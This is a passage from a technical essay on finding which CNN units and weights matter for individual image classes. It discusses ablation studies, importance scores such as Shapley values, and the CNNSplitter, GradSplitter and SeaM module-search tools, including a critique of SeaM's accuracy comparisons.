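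One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Another unit responded to waterfalls, and removing it lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

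The difference arises because overall accuracy averages over classes. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. A few other classes often improve slightly when a unit is removed, which offsets part of this loss. If removing an edge detector lowers accuracy by one point in every class, overall accuracy also falls by one point, about 16 times as much. The detector's selectivity is probably low, because edges appear in every class. Units that serve many classes therefore look more important when measured by overall accuracy. Low correlations like those Morcos and colleagues found could arise even if every selective unit were essential to its own class. Locating the weights for "bedroom" requires measuring accuracy class by class.

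The damage to the worst-hit of 365 classes tends to be large by chance, because it is the largest of many numbers. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which are fixed mixtures of all the units in a layer. Removing single units hurt the worst-hit class more than removing random directions, so picking the maximum does not fully explain the concentrated damage.

Single units can matter to particular classes, but selectivity may not identify which ones. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, more selective units tended to cause larger drops in accuracy on their most affected class, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 (negative because a drop counts as a negative change). Zhou and colleagues describe selectivity as a reasonably good predictor. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, call the same correlation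 relatively weak and point out that many highly selective units were unimportant even for single classes. Two of these three had worked on the original study, but their description seems closer to the number, since the selectivity ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the damage ranking (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

The correlation also compares two maxima that may belong to different classes. A unit might respond most to bedrooms but matter most for recognising hotel rooms. A second test by Zhou and colleagues addresses localisation more directly. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. They trained it on units from three trained copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It was wrong for most units, but its 38% accuracy was far above the 0.3% expected from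 picking one of 365 classes at random.

How a network was trained also affects what happens when units are removed. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, which switches off randomly chosen channels in that layer during training. This greatly reduced the largest class drop for every unit in that layer and increased it in the layer before. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced class-specific damage throughout the network. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks and Zhou and colleagues' basic AlexNet did not, which may explain some of the disagreement between their results.

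### Comparing units across layers

Selectivity increases with depth in most classifiers, while removing a unit tends to do more damage in early layers. This alone can produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage when a researcher ranks units from all layers together. In the CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues, the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship.

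Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a stronger version of the effect in fully connected networks trained on digits, clothes and CIFAR-10. They ranked neurons by mutual information and by a measure similar to selectivity, removed them cumulatively from the bottom or the top of the ranking, and averaged the results over 35 to 50 trained networks per setting.

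When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of a digit network together, removing those with the least information about the class did more damage than removing random ones. These low-scoring neurons were mostly in the first hidden layer, which detects general features that the second layer combines into class-specific ones. When they ranked each layer separately, they generally found that removing low-scoring neurons did less damage than random removal and removing high-scoring ones did more. They identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled.

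The correction has limits, since removing the least selective neurons in the second layer of the clothes network was worse than removing random ones. The relationship was also weaker in networks with batch normalisation or with sigmoid activations, which level off at both ends. Even so, the finding is a good reason to set cut-offs layer by layer, as Yu and colleagues did by keeping the top 10% of units in each of six layers.

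Selectivity may be most useful in the last layers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed growing numbers of channels from ResNet-50, either in order of selectivity or at random. Removing the most selective channels did less damage than random removal in the early and middle parts of the network, but more in the last part. This is plausible, since the layers just before the output have to separate the classes.

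### Changing selectivity during training

A removal test shows what happens to a network that learned to work with the unit in place. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this second question by changing selectivity during training. They trained networks to minimise

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity),

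where the average covers all convolutional layers. A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them.

A ResNet18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, reached 51.6% accuracy with an average selectivity of 0.35. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could reduce selectivity about 20-fold while lowering accuracy by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity with a positive α reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at α = 5 the ResNet18's accuracy dropped to about 25%.

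The penalty might cause a network to spread class information over several units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted sum of them still is. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in general, but less in the last two convolutional layers.

These results show that a network can classify well with little selectivity, but an ordinarily trained network may still depend on its selective units. A penalised network may learn a different solution, and the waterfall unit still matters in AlexNet. The removal tests are therefore more relevant for locating weights in an existing classifier.

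Ranadive and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to test when selectivity matters during training. In ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training images, then fell in the early and middle layers. Penalising it from the start made the network significantly worse, while penalising it only from the fifth pass made little difference. They describe the selective units that survive in these layers as vestiges of early training. If this is right, recordings can identify units that once helped the network recognise a class but no longer do much.

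### Redundant and cooperating units

Removing units one at a time can also miss redundant ones, as it does with h2 and h3 in the four-unit network. Leavitt and Morcos make this objection to earlier removal studies.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such cases by removing neurons in pairs. Their fully connected digit network had 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. For one pair, more than half of the sixes were recognised when either neuron was removed alone but misclassified when both were removed. Removing some pairs also produced larger gains in accuracy than removing their neurons separately. For example, removing one pair improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.2 points, compared with 3.1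 and 0.5 for the two neurons alone.

The results of Amjad and colleagues suggest that larger networks have much more redundancy. In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, which has 500 neurons, they had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons before the network could no longer classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance, so removing any one of them would reveal almost nothing. In the third hidden layer, by contrast, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing all 70 disabled the network, and removing all the others had a negligible effect. Activation scores separated needed from unneeded neurons well in this layer because most of the unneeded ones were inactive.

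Recordings of single neurons, by contrast, miss information that neurons carry only jointly. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two neurons that are each either on or off. Suppose a picture belongs to class A exactly when one neuron is on and the other is off. Each neuron can be on for half the pictures in each class, in which case a score based on single neurons is zero for both, even though the two together determine the class.

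Removing groups solves these problems in principle, but the number of groups is enormous. VGG-16, for example, has about 8.9 million pairs of filters. Zhou and colleagues used a greedy shortcut. They removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a class, then repeated the search in the damaged network. Averaged over all the classes of Places, removing five units from AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that some small groups are necessary for a class. It doesn't validate activation scores, because Zhou and colleagues chose the units by the damage their removal caused. The greedy method can also miss a pair like h2 and h3, since neither causes an error when removed first.

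### Estimating a removal without performing it

Several scores estimate the effect of removal and take less computing time than testing every unit or group. The simplest starts from the slope of the loss. Let C(h) be the loss when a neuron has activation h, with everything else fixed. Removing the neuron changes h to 0. If the loss were a straight line between the two points, its value at 0 would be

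C(0) ≈ C(h) − h · ∂C/∂h,

where ∂C/∂h is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. The size of the change is then

|C(0) − C(h)| ≈ |h · ∂C/∂h|.

The product of activation and gradient is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve using its slope, its curvature and so on. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used it to decide which units to remove from a network. For each unit, they average the product over all positions in the channel, take the absolute value, and then average over pictures. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all units. Yu and colleagues ranked units with a similar product, but used the gradient of a class score.

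The score uses the absolute value of the product of activation and gradient because, after enough training, the signed product averages out to about zero over the pictures, even for an important unit. Some pictures push the activation up and others push it down. If the products follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the score measures how strongly the unit's influence varies from picture to picture. Optimal Brain Damage, an older method, treats the first-order term as zero and uses the curvature instead. Molchanov and colleagues found it 30 times slower for scoring in their own implementation, though they say a better one could be only 50% slower.

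A slope describes only small changes, and removing a unit is often a large change. Suppose a class score depends on two units, a and b, which both have the value 1 for some picture. In a redundant pair, the score is the smaller of 1 and a + b, so either unit alone is enough for a score of 1. In a cooperating pair, the score is the larger of 0 and a + b − 1, so both units are needed.

| Measure for unit a | Redundant pair | Cooperating pair |
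|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score when a alone is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

With the redundant pair, a + b is 2, well above the cap of 1. A small change in a doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero, and the Taylor estimate misses the pair just as single removals do.

*Integrated gradients* avoids this by adding up the slope along the whole way from zero to the actual activations. If F is the class score, the value for unit a is

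a · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a (ta, tb) dt,

where t runs from 0, with both units off, to 1, with both at their actual values. For the redundant pair, the slope is 1 until t = ½, where a + b reaches the cap, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore ½ for each unit. For the cooperating pair, the slope is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, which again gives ½. In both cases the values add up to the full change in the score.

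*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a group's reward among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied them to the filters of convolutional networks. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S are working. The value of unit i, in a network of n units, is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|),

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. Put differently, one adds the units to the network in a random order, notes how much performance improves when i joins, and averages over all orders. In the redundant pair, whichever unit joins first adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets ½. In the cooperating pair the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, and each again gets ½.

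Both methods detect the redundant pair that single removals miss. But they give the same result for two units that can each perform the task alone and for two that are both necessary. A high Shapley value therefore shows that a unit contributes in some combinations, but not whether it is necessary or part of a small sufficient set.

Ghorbani and Zou also object that integrated gradients and similar methods, when applied to neurons, mostly explain a single prediction, capture interactions only between nearby layers, and need a performance measure that has gradients. Shapley values work with any measure, including accuracy on one class. They are also additive, so when classes are equal in size, a unit's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the separate classes. A unit with a large value for "bedroom" can therefore have a tiny value for accuracy across all 365 scenes,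 as in the removal tests.

There are too many subsets to evaluate, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by removing units from the full network one at a time, in random orders. They replace each removed unit's output with its average over a set of images. Once performance falls below a threshold, they stop measuring and treat the remaining contributions as zero. They also stop sampling units that clearly belong inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut made the calculation roughly ten times faster.

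Ghorbani and Zou applied their method to Inception-v3, a network with 17,216 filters trained on ImageNet. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. They also report that their method identifies important filters better than common approaches based on activation patterns.

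### Comparing the scores with true removal

Molchanov and colleagues tested how well scores that take little compute predict the damage from removing a single unit. They fine-tuned AlexNet and VGG-16 on photographs of 200 bird species or 102 kinds of flower, then removed each unit in turn and recorded the absolute change in loss. They repeated the removals with AlexNet on its original ImageNet task, using 5,000 training pictures. The table gives the rank correlations between each score and this change in loss, with units ranked within their own layer.

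| Network and task | Size of weights | Share of activations above zero | Average activation | Optimal Brain Damage | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

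Average activation did fairly well on the birds and flowers. This is consistent with Morcos and colleagues, because average activation and selectivity are different scores. A unit can be highly active on every class and have a selectivity of zero. Part of the correlation may come from the method of removal. Setting a strongly active unit to zero changes the next layer's input more than setting a weakly active one to zero, whether or not the unit helps distinguish the classes.

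On ImageNet, average activation was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.09, while activation times gradient still reached 0.58. This may be because a large network adapted to birds or flowers no longer needs many units from its earlier training, and these are now only weakly active, whereas the ImageNet network uses most of its units. In that case, average activation would mainly detect idle units. Counting how often a unit fires, which resembles the coverage counts in ReMoS, did worse than average activation in all five comparisons.

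The measured ranking used as the standard is fairly stable. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports a correlation of 95.67% between rankings computed from training images and from test images. But the ranking only measures the effect of removing one unit at a time from an intact network. When Molchanov and colleagues used the measured ranking to remove many units from VGG-16, they got better accuracy by starting with the units whose removal changed the loss least in either direction than by starting with those whose removal had improved it. This was because large changes, even favourable ones, accumulated and made the network unstable.

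Retraining weakens the connection further. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters in one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, a network slightly larger than VGG-16. After one pass through the training images, its top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among its top five guesses) was within a point of the original. Even with about 80% of the layer's filters gone, it recovered to within four points. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) found almost no relationship between the scores of the removed parts and accuracy after retraining. The rank correlations were −0.006 for weight size and 0.046 for activation times gradient, neither reliably different from zero. Accuracy after retraining is therefore a poor test of whether a score located the weights that the original network used.

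### Removing single weights

Removals are harder to test when the removed part is smaller. This affects Chen and colleagues' finding that the most important tenth of weights overlaps by at most about 25% with the largest tenth. That finding is about weight size, not activation scores, but the same difficulty applies to any method meant to locate individual weights.

Chen and colleagues warn that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by an amount close to noise, which makes their importance ranking more reliable for LeNet, a small early convolutional network, than for the ResNets. Their CIFAR-10 test set had 6,000 images, so accuracy could take only 6,001 values. Many of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights must tie, and one or two borderline images can determine which weights rank in the top tenth.

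Random errors in a ranking pull its overlap with any other ranking towards the 10% expected by chance, so the true agreement between size and importance may be higher than 25%. Chen and colleagues also trained LeNet on charts of futures prices and found an overlap of 42% in the top tenth. The overlap may be higher because LeNet is smaller, but the images and the task were also different. They report no variance estimates for any of these results, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from noise.

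## Searching for weights by task performance

Accuracy-driven search looks directly for a combination of units that could perform the task alone. It proposes a mask, runs the resulting subnetwork on pictures from the target task, and uses its accuracy to propose a better mask. Removing units one at a time doesn't identify such a combination, because it only shows how much the network depends on each unit while all the others are in place.

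The main difficulty is the number of possible masks. A mask keeps or removes each weight, so a network with L weights has 2ᴸ possible masks. A computer could test all 32,768 masks for a toy network with 15 weights. But ResNet-20, a small network by current standards, has about 270,000 weights, and its number of masks has more than 81,000 digits. Masking whole filters reduces the number, but the count for VGG-16's 4,224 filters still has 1,272 digits. A search on networks of this size can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the masks, and its success depends on how it chooses them. Binhang Qi and colleagues at Beihang University built three search tools that make this choice in different ways.

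### Evolving masks over filters

The first tool, CNNSplitter, comes from *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2022). It is meant to repair a classifier that is bad at one class by borrowing the relevant part of a better classifier. CNNSplitter splits the better classifier into one module per class, each defined by a mask over filters. When it removes a filter, it also removes the slices of the next layer's filters that would have taken the missing channel as input. The modules therefore have fewer weights than the original classifier, whereas Pan's convolutional modules keep every weight.

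CNNSplitter finds the masks with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps 100 candidate masks for each class, scores them and selects the best 50 as parents. To make new masks, it cuts two parents at the same point and swaps the pieces, then flips each entry with a probability of 0.1. It repeats this for up to 200 generations.

To score the masks, CNNSplitter combines one module for each class into a team. Every module contributes the score for its own class, and the highest score decides the answer. The team's fitness is

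fitness = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × difference,

where the difference is the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between the modules' sets of filters. Without the second term, the simplest way to get high accuracy would be to keep every filter in every module. On CIFAR-10, one of the full networks has an accuracy of 0.898. Ten complete copies of it would have a difference of 0 and a fitness of 0.9 × 0.898 = 0.808. The modules that CNNSplitter found have an accuracy of 0.861 and a difference of 0.528, which gives 0.827, so they win despite being less accurate.

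This formula rewards modules for being different, but not for being small. If all ten classes need the same edge detector, keeping it in all ten modules makes them less different, so the formula slightly favors dropping it from some of them. Low overlap between the modules therefore comes partly from the scoring, and is weak evidence that the network itself uses separate weights for different classes.

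A genetic algorithm cannot effectively search 2⁴²²⁴ masks, so CNNSplitter first shortens the masks by grouping filters and using one entry per group. It sums each filter's output channel, averages the sums over pictures of the target class, ranks the filters in each layer by the result and groups filters of similar rank. Layers with fewer than 256 filters get 10 groups and the rest get 100, which leaves 940 entries for VGG-16. An activation score therefore determines which filters the search keeps or removes together.

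CNNSplitter also bases its starting masks on how sensitive each layer is to losing filters. It removes between 10% and 90% of the filters from one layer at a time and measures the accuracy. If accuracy drops by no more than about five points when a layer loses 90% of its filters, the starting masks remove 50–90% of that layer's groups. In more sensitive layers, they remove 10–50%.

The last shortcut reduces the number of teams to test. With 100 masks for each of ten classes, there are 100¹⁰ possible teams, and testing them all would take years per generation. CNNSplitter instead divides the classes into five pairs, tests the 10,000 combinations of masks for each pair, and joins only the best combinations into larger teams. This takes about 90,000 tests per generation, or roughly a minute and a half.

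Qi and colleagues reran the search without the grouping or without the informed start. They used a plain network with 13 convolutional layers and a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. Both were trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photos. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting teams.

| Network and data | Full network | No groups | Random groups | Random start | Activation groups and informed start |
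|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 27.5% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 86.1% |
| Plain, SVHN | 95.4% | 24.3% | 25.1% | 92.0% | 93.9% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 72.7% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Residual, SVHN | 95.1% | 90.3% | 92.5% | 93.3% | 93.5% |

The search caused the failures in the plain network. Any mask over groups can also be written as a mask over single filters, so the ungrouped search, which ended at 27.5%, could have found the masks that reached 86.1%. A poor result from a genetic algorithm is therefore weak evidence that no good subnetwork exists. The table also contains some of the better evidence for activation scores. Grouping the plain network's filters by activation worked far better than grouping them at random, although the advantage was only one or two points in the residual network.

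On average, the modules kept 56.76% of the filters, and the teams were 2.89 points less accurate than the full networks. Qi and colleagues then used single modules to patch 90 weak classifiers, replacing each classifier's score for one class with the module's. Precision, the share of pictures assigned to a class that belong to it, rose by an average of 12.54 points. Recall, the share of the class's pictures that the classifier finds, rose by an average of 2.14 points, but that gain came from classifiers that had been trained too briefly. For oversimplified and overfitted classifiers, average recall fell in every combination of network and dataset.

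### From evolution to gradients

A genetic algorithm uses a single fitness score for each candidate, so finding which of the hundreds of mask entries to change takes trial and error. A gradient shows whether a small increase in each entry would help or hurt, for all entries at once. Qi and colleagues used gradients in GradSplitter, which searches over the same kind of filter masks and trains all ten modules together.

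Gradient-based training can only adjust values that change gradually, but a mask entry is either 0 or 1. GradSplitter therefore stores an adjustable number for each entry. If the number is above zero, the entry is 1 and the filter's output passes through unchanged. Otherwise the entry is 0, which sets the output to zero. All the numbers start positive, so the search begins with the complete network.

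Training cannot use the true gradient to adjust the number behind an entry because of this threshold. Raising that number from 0.30 to 0.31, for example, leaves the entry at 1 and changes nothing in the network, so the gradient is zero. At the threshold itself, the entry jumps and the gradient is undefined. The *straight-through estimator* gets around this by ignoring the threshold when it calculates gradients. The forward pass still uses the actual 0 or 1, but the backward pass calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in the entry and uses that slope as the gradient for the number behind it. This estimate is wrong for any single small step, but many such steps can add up until the number crosses zero and the entry changes. GradSplitter also limits each estimated gradient to the range from −1 to 1.

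The quantity that GradSplitter minimises is

loss = cross-entropy + β × (share of filters kept).

Cross-entropy rises as the team assigns less probability to the right class. β is usually 0.1. Unlike CNNSplitter's fitness function, this loss penalises size directly.

GradSplitter also adds a small head to each module, because a masked copy for one class may give that class the highest score on every picture. Pan and Rajan's stripped copies had the same problem. The head has a layer of ten neurons followed by a layer of one, and turns the ten class scores into a single number between 0 and 1. GradSplitter trains only the heads for the first five passes through the pictures. It then alternates between five passes that train the masks and heads together and two that train only the heads, which lets accuracy recover after filters are removed.

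GradSplitter's modules kept 36.88% of the filters on average, compared with 56.76% for CNNSplitter's, and the teams lost only 0.58 points of accuracy. Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to where the filters are. In the plain CIFAR-10 network, GradSplitter kept more filters in the first six convolutional layers, which detect general features, and fewer in the last seven. Early filters are applied at more positions because their inputs are larger, so the modules needed slightly more arithmetic than CNNSplitter's despite having fewer filters. GradSplitter's trained output heads may also have improved its accuracy. CNNSplitter has no heads and uses the masked network's scores directly, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better search from the effect of the heads.

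### SeaM and single weights

Both of these tools keep or remove whole filters. SeaM, which Qi and colleagues presented in 2023, has one mask entry for every weight. This makes the search space much larger, but it also lets SeaM work on fully connected layers, which have no filters. Csordás and colleagues had already used learned masks over single weights to look for modules.

SeaM minimises

O = L_ce + α × L_wr.

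L_ce is the average cross-entropy on images of the target task. For one image it is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the subnetwork assigns to the correct class. L_wr is the retention rate, (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L)/L, where mᵢ is the mask entry for weight i. The factor α sets the strength of the penalty for keeping weights.

SeaM computes each mask entry from a number that Qi and colleagues call the weight's *relevance* to the target problem. The entry is 1 if the relevance is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the search updates the relevance with the straight-through estimator. SeaM keeps the values of the original weights fixed but trains a head, a fully connected layer that takes the original network's class scores and produces one output for each class in the target task. The search starts with all weights in place, updates the mask and the head together, and stops when O no longer improves.

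In a simplified example of one update, four weights feed a score z directly and the head doesn't change. The probability of the target class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), α is 1 and the step size is 0.1. For a picture of the target class, the products of the four weights and their inputs are 2, −1, 0.1 and 1.5. The fourth weight is currently removed, so z = 2 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which gives a probability of 0.75 and a cross-entropy of 0.29.

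The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to z is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The slope for each mask entry is −0.25 times the weight's contribution. The retention rate adds α/L = 1/4 to each mask entry's slope. The new relevance is the old one minus 0.1 times this total.

| Weight | Contribution | Old relevance | Slope from cross-entropy | Slope from retention | New relevance | Mask entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
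| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.045 | stays 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 1 to 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.025 | 0.25 | −0.0025 | 1 to 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.01 | −0.375 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0 to 1 |

The update removes weight 2 because it lowers the score of a picture that should score high. It also removes weight 3, which raises the score, but too little to offset the penalty for keeping it. The update restores weight 4, which is possible because the straight-through estimator gives removed weights a gradient too. The new score is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, the cross-entropy falls to 0.03 and the retention rate falls from 3/4 to 2/4, so the objective drops from 1.04 to 0.53.

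In a real search, each slope is an average over many pictures. On a picture of another class, weight 2's negative contribution would be a reason to keep it. The penalty per weight is also far smaller in a real network. VGG-16 has about 15 million weights, so with α = 1 the penalty is about 1/15,000,000 per weight, and a weight needs only a tiny average benefit to keep its relevance from falling. Weight sharing made it hard to get from important neurons to important weights, but it isn't a problem here, because the gradient of a convolutional weight sums its effects at all the positions where it acts.

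The slope for a mask entry is the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. This is the same kind of first-order estimate as the activation-times-gradient score of Molchanov and colleagues, and it can be just as wrong about the effect of removing a weight completely. SeaM has the advantage of recalculating the slope after every update. When one of two redundant weights is removed, the slope for the other becomes steeper, and the search can adjust.

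### Cross-entropy as a stand-in for accuracy

CNNSplitter uses accuracy directly, as part of its fitness formula. GradSplitter and SeaM search by gradient and use cross-entropy instead. Accuracy changes only when some picture's highest-scoring class changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, while cross-entropy responds to every change in probability. Qi and colleagues' description of SeaM as guided directly by measures such as classification accuracy is therefore not literally true.

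Cross-entropy is much closer to task performance than an activation is, because it compares the network's output with the correct label. But a subnetwork with lower cross-entropy can still be less accurate. Suppose one subnetwork gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on each of two pictures in a two-class task. It gets both right, with an average cross-entropy of 0.67. Another gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the first picture and 0.40 on the second. It gets only one right, but its average cross-entropy is lower, at 0.46.

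The four-unit network from the first section shows how this affects which weights survive. Take its four outgoing weights as the ones to mask, and turn d into a probability of class A in the same way as z above. Keeping only the weight from h2 gives d = 1 on picture A and −1 on picture B, with an average cross-entropy of 0.31. Adding the weight from h3 raises d on A to 3 and lowers the average to 0.18. Both versions classify both pictures correctly, so a search for the smallest mask with full accuracy would keep one weight. SeaM's objective depends on the price:

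| Weights kept | Cross-entropy | Objective with α = 1 | Objective with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From h2 only | 0.313 | 0.563 | 0.438 |
| From h2 and h3 | 0.181 | 0.681 | 0.431 |

The single weight is better with α = 1, but the pair is slightly better with α = 0.5 because the second weight makes the network more confident about an answer it already gets right. When a single weight is better, the one from h3 does exactly as well as the one from h2.

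The number of weights that a search keeps thus partly depends on how heavily the researcher penalizes keeping them. Qi and colleagues varied this penalty, β, in GradSplitter on the plain CIFAR-10 network. The modules kept 54.4% of the filters with β = 0.01 and 41.2% with β = 0.1, while accuracy was almost the same, at 89.2% and 88.9%. At higher values the modules were larger, keeping 46.1% of the filters with β = 0.5 and all of them with β = 1.0. Qi and colleagues warn that a high β can remove many filters at once and make accuracy collapse. GradSplitter prioritizes accuracy when it selects the final modules, so with β = 1.0 it probably fell back on masks from before the collapse.

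### A tenth of the weights

Qi and colleagues ran SeaM on two kinds of task. In the yes-or-no tasks, a subnetwork classifies pictures as belonging to one particular class or not. They made one subnetwork for each CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 class in both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, for a total of 220. In the group tasks, a subnetwork distinguishes between several related classes. They used the 20 groups of five classes that come with CIFAR-100 and, for ResNet-50, 64 groups of 2 to 119 ImageNet classes. They searched on training pictures and measured accuracy on separate test pictures.

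| Network, data and task | Weights removed | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of subnetworks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, yes or no | 95.93% | 96.50% | 97.12% | 0.62 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100, yes or no | 90.39% | 86.82% | 92.93% | 6.12 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, yes or no | 88.89% | 95.64% | 95.81% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100, yes or no | 89.29% | 83.97% | 90.92% | 6.95 |
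| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100, five classes | 85.71% | 68.29% | 82.76% | 14.47 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 2–119 classes | 89.16% | 78.83% | 85.63% | 6.80 |
| Average | 89.89% | | | 5.85 |

In VGG-16, an average of 0.62 million of the 15.25 million weights were enough to recognise one CIFAR-10 class, so about 96% could be removed. The percentages for ResNet-20 are less exact than they look, because Qi and colleagues calculated them from counts rounded to the nearest 10,000 weights. A subnetwork listed with 0.03 million weights could have anywhere from 25,000 to 35,000, so the share removed could be between about 87% and 91%.

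The subnetworks needed 74.71% less arithmetic on average, but their running time fell by only 42.41%, even with software that skips zeros. This is partly because a network also spends time on steps that involve no weights, such as the ReLU.

ResNet-20 needed about 0.03 million weights to recognise one CIFAR-100 class and 0.04 million to distinguish five. Qi and colleagues suggest that the numbers are so close because different classes share features, so the weights for an additional class may already be there. This is plausible, but the two searches used different penalties on subnetwork size. The default settings in their published SeaM code are α = 1.5 for the yes-or-no tasks on this network and α = 2 for the five-class tasks. The larger penalty probably made the five-class subnetworks smaller.

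### Choosing among five classes or a hundred

Surprisingly, the network became 5.85 points more accurate after losing nine tenths of its weights. Qi and colleagues suggest that removing irrelevant weights fits the network to the target problem. Another possible explanation is that the subnetworks had an easier task. In a five-class task, a subnetwork has only five possible answers. If the original network had to choose among all 100 classes, it could label a picture of a boy "bear". A subnetwork with outputs only for baby, boy, girl, man and woman could not make that error.

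The published figures strongly suggest that the original network was tested with all its classes as possible answers. The VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks came from Yaofo Chen's *PyTorch CIFAR Models*, a public collection that lists an accuracy of 68.83% for ResNet-20 on all 100 classes. SeaM's figure for the same network on the five-class tasks is 68.29%. The 20 groups are equal in size and together contain all 100 classes, so the average over the groups should be close to the overall accuracy if every class remained a possible answer. Limiting the answers to the five classes in each group would almost certainly have raised the average, since any image classified correctly among 100 classes would also be classified correctly among those five.

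The yes-or-no tasks fit the same pattern. Suppose the original network answers "yes" when the target class has the highest of all 100 scores, and half the test pictures belong to the target class. ResNet-20 recognises 68.83% of the target pictures on average. Its errors, 31.17% of all pictures, are spread over 99 wrong classes, so it mistakes a picture from another class for the target only about 0.3% of the time. The expected accuracy is therefore (68.83 + 99.69)/2 = 84.3%, close to SeaM's figure of 84.0%. The same calculation also comes close to SeaM's figures for the other three networks.

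| Network and data | Accuracy on all classes in Chen's collection | Expected yes-or-no accuracy | SeaM's figure for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 94.16% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 74.00% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.60% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 68.83% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

The evidence for ImageNet is weaker. The PyTorch forum thread *Reported results of the pretrained model trained on ImageNet2012 are tested on which dataset* lists a 23.85% error for ResNet-50, or 76.15% accuracy over all 1,000 classes. SeaM's figure for the original model is close, at 78.83%, but it is an average over groups of different sizes, so it need not match the overall accuracy.

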